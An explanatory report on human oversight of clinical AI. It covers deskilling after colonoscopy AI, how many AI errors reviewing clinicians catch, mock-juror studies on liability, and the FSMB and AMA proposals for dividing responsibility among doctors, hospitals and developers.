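Detection of growths in colonoscopies done without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may have got used to the software pointing out growths and searched less carefully without it.

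The study cannot prove that explanation, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to be exposed to AI. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, although the fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The doctors may also have been more rushed, since the study recorded 795 examinations in the earlier three months and 1,382 in the later three. Even with AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before AI was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. This hints that something besides lost skill may have lowered detection. The study was also too short to show whether the decline would continue, or whether the doctors would recover if they stopped using AI.

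The possibility that clinicians may lose skills is still a reason for hospitals to check whether a validation holds once the system is in use. AHRQ notes that pilots lost some of their manual skills after autopilots became common in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the industry responded with research, redesign and training. In a survey reported in Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 74% of clinicians named loss of skill as one of the greatest risks of relying too much on AI, although this is their opinion and not a measurement of lost skill.

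To detect a decline in clinicians' skills in time, a hospital has to measure how well they perform without the AI. A training register would not show the decline, because experienced doctors remain qualified as their skills fade, and neither would a test of the software. Even the joint accuracy of doctor and AI might hold steady until the software failed and the doctor had to notice. An endoscopy unit could measure unaided performance by switching the software off on randomly chosen days and tracking the detection rate, which would also keep its doctors in practice. Patients examined on those days would lose whatever benefit the software brings, so the unit would have to limit the number of such days.

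## Whether clinician approval prevents errors or only assigns responsibility

Hospitals have clinicians approve an AI system's output both to catch errors and to make someone answerable for the result. A doctor whose skills have faded may catch very few errors, but their signature still identifies who is answerable for the decision.

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) cites a study in which junior clinicians found only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. Suppose a hospital's reviewers found the same share in 1,000 AI drafts, 50 of which each contained one false statement. They would stop about eight of the 50 and approve the other 42. An auditor who checked only for signatures would find a named clinician for every draft and miss the 42 errors.

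In a *Lancet* article summarised in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that clinician review works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They blame time pressure, automation bias and the way institutions work. Their claim fits many of the experiments with wrong diagnostic advice, but it is too sweeping for tasks such as editing dictated notes, where reviewers have caught most serious errors.

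Duke Health's *Comment* describes four things reviewers need for their judgement to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical way to intervene. A course can provide only the knowledge. A trained nurse who must review 60 alerts in an hour and cannot stop a treatment still lacks the other three.

### The case for keeping clinicians answerable

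US state medical boards can suspend a doctor's licence but have no power over the software the doctor uses. In April 2024 their national federation, the FSMB, adopted a policy titled *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, which describes the physician as "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. The policy is not binding, but according to JD Supra, the federation represents 71 boards, which have the authority to regulate physicians who use AI.

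The federation expects a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation to be able to give a reason for doing so. A doctor who can't may have fallen below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. The federation also expects a doctor who departs from the recommendation to record why, and the reason should generally be that following it would have meant substandard care.

These rules also apply to systems too complex for anyone to explain. The doctor should offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how the AI reached its output, but doesn't have to describe each step. This requirement may improve the record more than the decision, because a doctor can also find a plausible interpretation for a wrong answer.

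The federation also wants hospitals to educate physicians about each tool, give them reports on its performance, and regularly review how well it works. A performance report would be a much better basis than a guess about the algorithm for accepting or rejecting an alert.

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard make a different case for keeping clinicians answerable. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their October 2026 commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing written cases. But they argue that choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, and that there is no single correct answer to this.

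Suppose an AI correctly finds that an 85-year-old woman has an irregular heartbeat that could cause a stroke. A blood thinner would reduce that risk but make bleeding more likely, and she has fallen twice this year. A more accurate diagnosis would not settle whether she should take the drug. Parsons and Rodman think a clinician should help her decide, and they describe the clinician's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows".

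They add that this ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in how it turns out. A doctor who approves 60 refill requests in ten minutes would not meet that condition, even though the doctor's name would be on each one.

Their point about patients' values is strong, and better software does not weaken it. They also believe a clinician who must answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". That is probably true, but it helps patients only if the decisions that get doctors into trouble are also the ones that harm patients.

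### The thyroid nodule

In The BMJ's thyroid example, an AI flags a nodule that the doctor thinks is a harmless cyst. The result of accepting or overriding the warning depends on whether the AI or the doctor is right.

| | The nodule is harmless | The nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepts the warning | The patient has a needless biopsy | The doctor finds the cancer |
| Doctor overrides the warning | The patient avoids a biopsy, and the doctor has to document and justify the decision | Diagnosis and treatment come late, and the doctor may be liable |

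Suppose the doctor sees 100 such nodules and is right about 98 of them. Accepting every warning would lead to 98 needless biopsies and the prompt diagnosis of two cancers. Overriding them all would avoid those needless biopsies but delay both diagnoses. Which policy is better for patients depends on how harmful a biopsy is compared with a delay.

The doctor's legal risk comes almost entirely from the two delayed diagnoses, because either patient could sue and show the court that the software had warned the doctor. The 98 people who avoided a biopsy may never know it. A cautious doctor may therefore order all 100 biopsies even if overriding the AI would be better for patients as a group.

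Doctors are under less pressure to agree with the AI when it labels a nodule harmless and they suspect cancer, because ordering a biopsy rarely looks negligent. Fear of blame is therefore more likely to stop doctors from rejecting false alarms than from catching cancers the AI missed.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. They object that this shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors.

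Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers made a similar complaint in JAMA Health Forum in 2025. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, they think hospitals place an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians, who must reject wrong advice and follow good advice, often without knowing how the AI reached its answer. They cite research in which people consistently saw physicians as more liable for AI-related harm than hospitals, vendors or regulators.

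One proposal is for health care organisations to share doctors' burden by giving them checklists and simulation training, and by tracking patients' outcomes to learn where each AI tool works well. Tracking seems the most valuable of these, because doctors struggle to detect a tool's faults from their own cases.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, so researchers ask members of the public to judge invented ones. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a nonstandard dose five times as large, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's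 decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The table shows average ratings from the two studies, where higher numbers mean the decision seemed more reasonable.

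| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults, 2023 (1,358) | German physicians, 2023–24 (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

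(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

Among doctors who gave the same dose, those the AI agreed with were rated 1.22 points higher by US adults in 2020 and 0.42 points higher in 2023. In each year, the increase was the same for both doses. Tacconelli and colleagues say they replicated the earlier result, and the pattern did hold, but the advantage was only about a third as large. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the two groups of participants may have differed in other ways.

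These results suggest that agreeing with the AI does not always help a doctor avoid blame. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, participants in the later study rated doctors who accepted the advice about the same as those who rejected it. They rated doctors clearly worse for rejecting advice to give standard care, but many colleagues would have questioned that decision even without an AI.

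Radiologists may have a stronger incentive to agree with AI than to disagree with it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the same team had earlier found mock jurors less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI than one who had disagreed. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

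In a study of how the order of work affects blame, reported in March 2026, 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI's warning. In the other, the radiologist looked both before and after the warning. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice.

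If the two groups were about equal in size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. In both versions the radiologist missed the bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage, so the extra reading protected the radiologist but did not help the patient.

A second reading might catch some bleeds in a real department, but the experiment could not measure that. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, told AJMC (2026) that reading twice would take more time but reduce liability when the radiologist still misses a problem. Nobody yet knows whether reading twice would reduce blame when the AI misses the problem too (AJMC, 2026).

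The main weakness of all these experiments is that participants read a short account alone, without hearing opposing experts or discussing the case with other jurors, so their answers do not predict how often real patients would win.

### What courts and lawmakers have decided

Very little law deals directly with mistakes made with medical AI. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case that reached Alabama's Supreme Court in 2023 and involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

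The ruling applies only in Alabama, but it shows how a contract clause giving clinicians the final say can move legal responsibility away from a developer. The reported reason for the ruling did not depend on whether doctors could detect the tool's mistakes.

Courts elsewhere may disagree. Martin Hilbert, a professor who studies algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that US courts are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. This is his interpretation of a developing area of law, and it concerns AI in general.

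Patients may struggle to prove their case against anyone. In Medical Brief, the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen says a patient may be unable to get information about how the product works, or to show that the AI caused the bad result. He adds that the doctor, hospital and developer may blame one another, and may already have signed contracts that reallocate liability among them.

The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made some evidence about AI easier for claimants to obtain, but withdrew it in 2025. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* (Popa, Gîndac and colleagues, 2026) explains that national rules therefore still decide most questions of liability. The study tested 109 people working in one Romanian health care network on the relevant law. Their average score was 11.6 out of 20, so many clinicians may be approving AI outputs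 without knowing what they could be liable for.

### How the American Medical Association would divide responsibility

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants legislators to settle some of these questions. In late October 2026 it published a brief that sets out separate duties for physicians, AI developers and health care organisations. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when they do not control how others build and deploy the tools. According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These typically make a customer cover the vendor's losses if someone sues.

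Two weeks later the AMA called for state and federal laws along these lines. Under its proposals, as Bettelheim describes them:

- **Physicians** would have protection from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- **Developers** would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
- **Hospitals, insurers and vendors** would be responsible for harmful errors when they require physicians to use a particular product.

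The AMA's best example is an AI that gives a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results. The physician may have no way to check what data the AI received, so blaming the physician would do little to prevent the next error. A hospital that had to pay for such errors would have good reason to test the tool and its data feeds.

The words "as intended" could remove much of this protection. If a developer instructs physicians to verify every output, it could argue that any physician who missed an error had not used the product as intended. Legislators would need to say how much checking a physician can reasonably do.

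The AMA represents physicians, and other groups have their own interests. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, doesn't want the FDA to impose monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Physicians are also divided over legal responsibility. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI's adverse outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

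A patient can hold someone responsible even if no clinician approves each output. In Utah's prescription pilot, for example, patients kept their right to sue. An insured company could compensate a patient at least as well as a doctor could, but it could not talk through the risks with the patient or share in the decision, as Parsons and Rodman want a clinician to do.

### Whether a training record protects a hospital

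No reported ruling appears to settle whether proof of clinician training protects a hospital when its AI contributes to an injury. The mock-juror experiments described above did not test this question, and Tacconelli and colleagues left hospitals' own liability for adopting a tool to future research.

A record of the doctor's training on the tool might persuade jurors that the hospital had taken reasonable care. It might also persuade them that the doctor had learned about the tool's errors and should have noticed the one at issue, which would shift blame from the hospital to its employee. But the record could also hurt the hospital. The patient's lawyer could ask what the course taught about the tool's error rate, and the hospital would look careless if it had never measured one.

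The experiment with one and two readings gives hospitals some reason to think that visible procedure reduces blame even when it doesn't prevent the error. Training records also rarely contain unfavorable results. A test with planted errors might show that staff catch only 40% of them, and a lawyer could later use that result to argue that the hospital knew its safeguard was weak. A hospital that cared only about lawsuits might therefore train its staff without testing them this way.

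That choice could be a mistake even on financial grounds. Suppose 100 dangerous AI errors reach a hospital's clinicians each year and the clinicians catch 40. Suppose also that one in 20 of the patients affected by the other 60 sues, and that the hospital's chance of losing each suit equals the share of mock jurors who found against the radiologist.

| | Errors that reach patients | Lawsuits | Chance of losing | Expected losses in court |
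|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60 | 3 | 75% | 2.25 |
| Better-looking procedure, same catch rate | 60 | 3 | 53% | 1.6 |
| Same procedure, catch rate raised to 60% | 40 | 2 | 75% | 1.5 |

The two improvements save the hospital about the same amount in court, but only the higher catch rate protects another 20 patients. Real verdicts will not follow these percentages. A hospital may find it cheaper to improve its paperwork than its catch rate.

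Measured results can also help doctors and hospitals in court. Penn State reports that mock jurors were more lenient towards radiologists when they knew the AI's error rates. A doctor who overrode an alert could point out that most of the tool's alerts are false, but only if someone had counted the false alerts. A hospital that found a low catch rate and then restricted the tool could show that it had acted on the problem.

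Researchers could test the legal value of a training record by showing mock jurors four versions of the same injury case, with or without a completed course and with or without a measured catch rate. The results would help legislators who are considering the AMA's request. If a certificate alone protected hospitals, legislators could make any legal protection depend on measured error rates as well.
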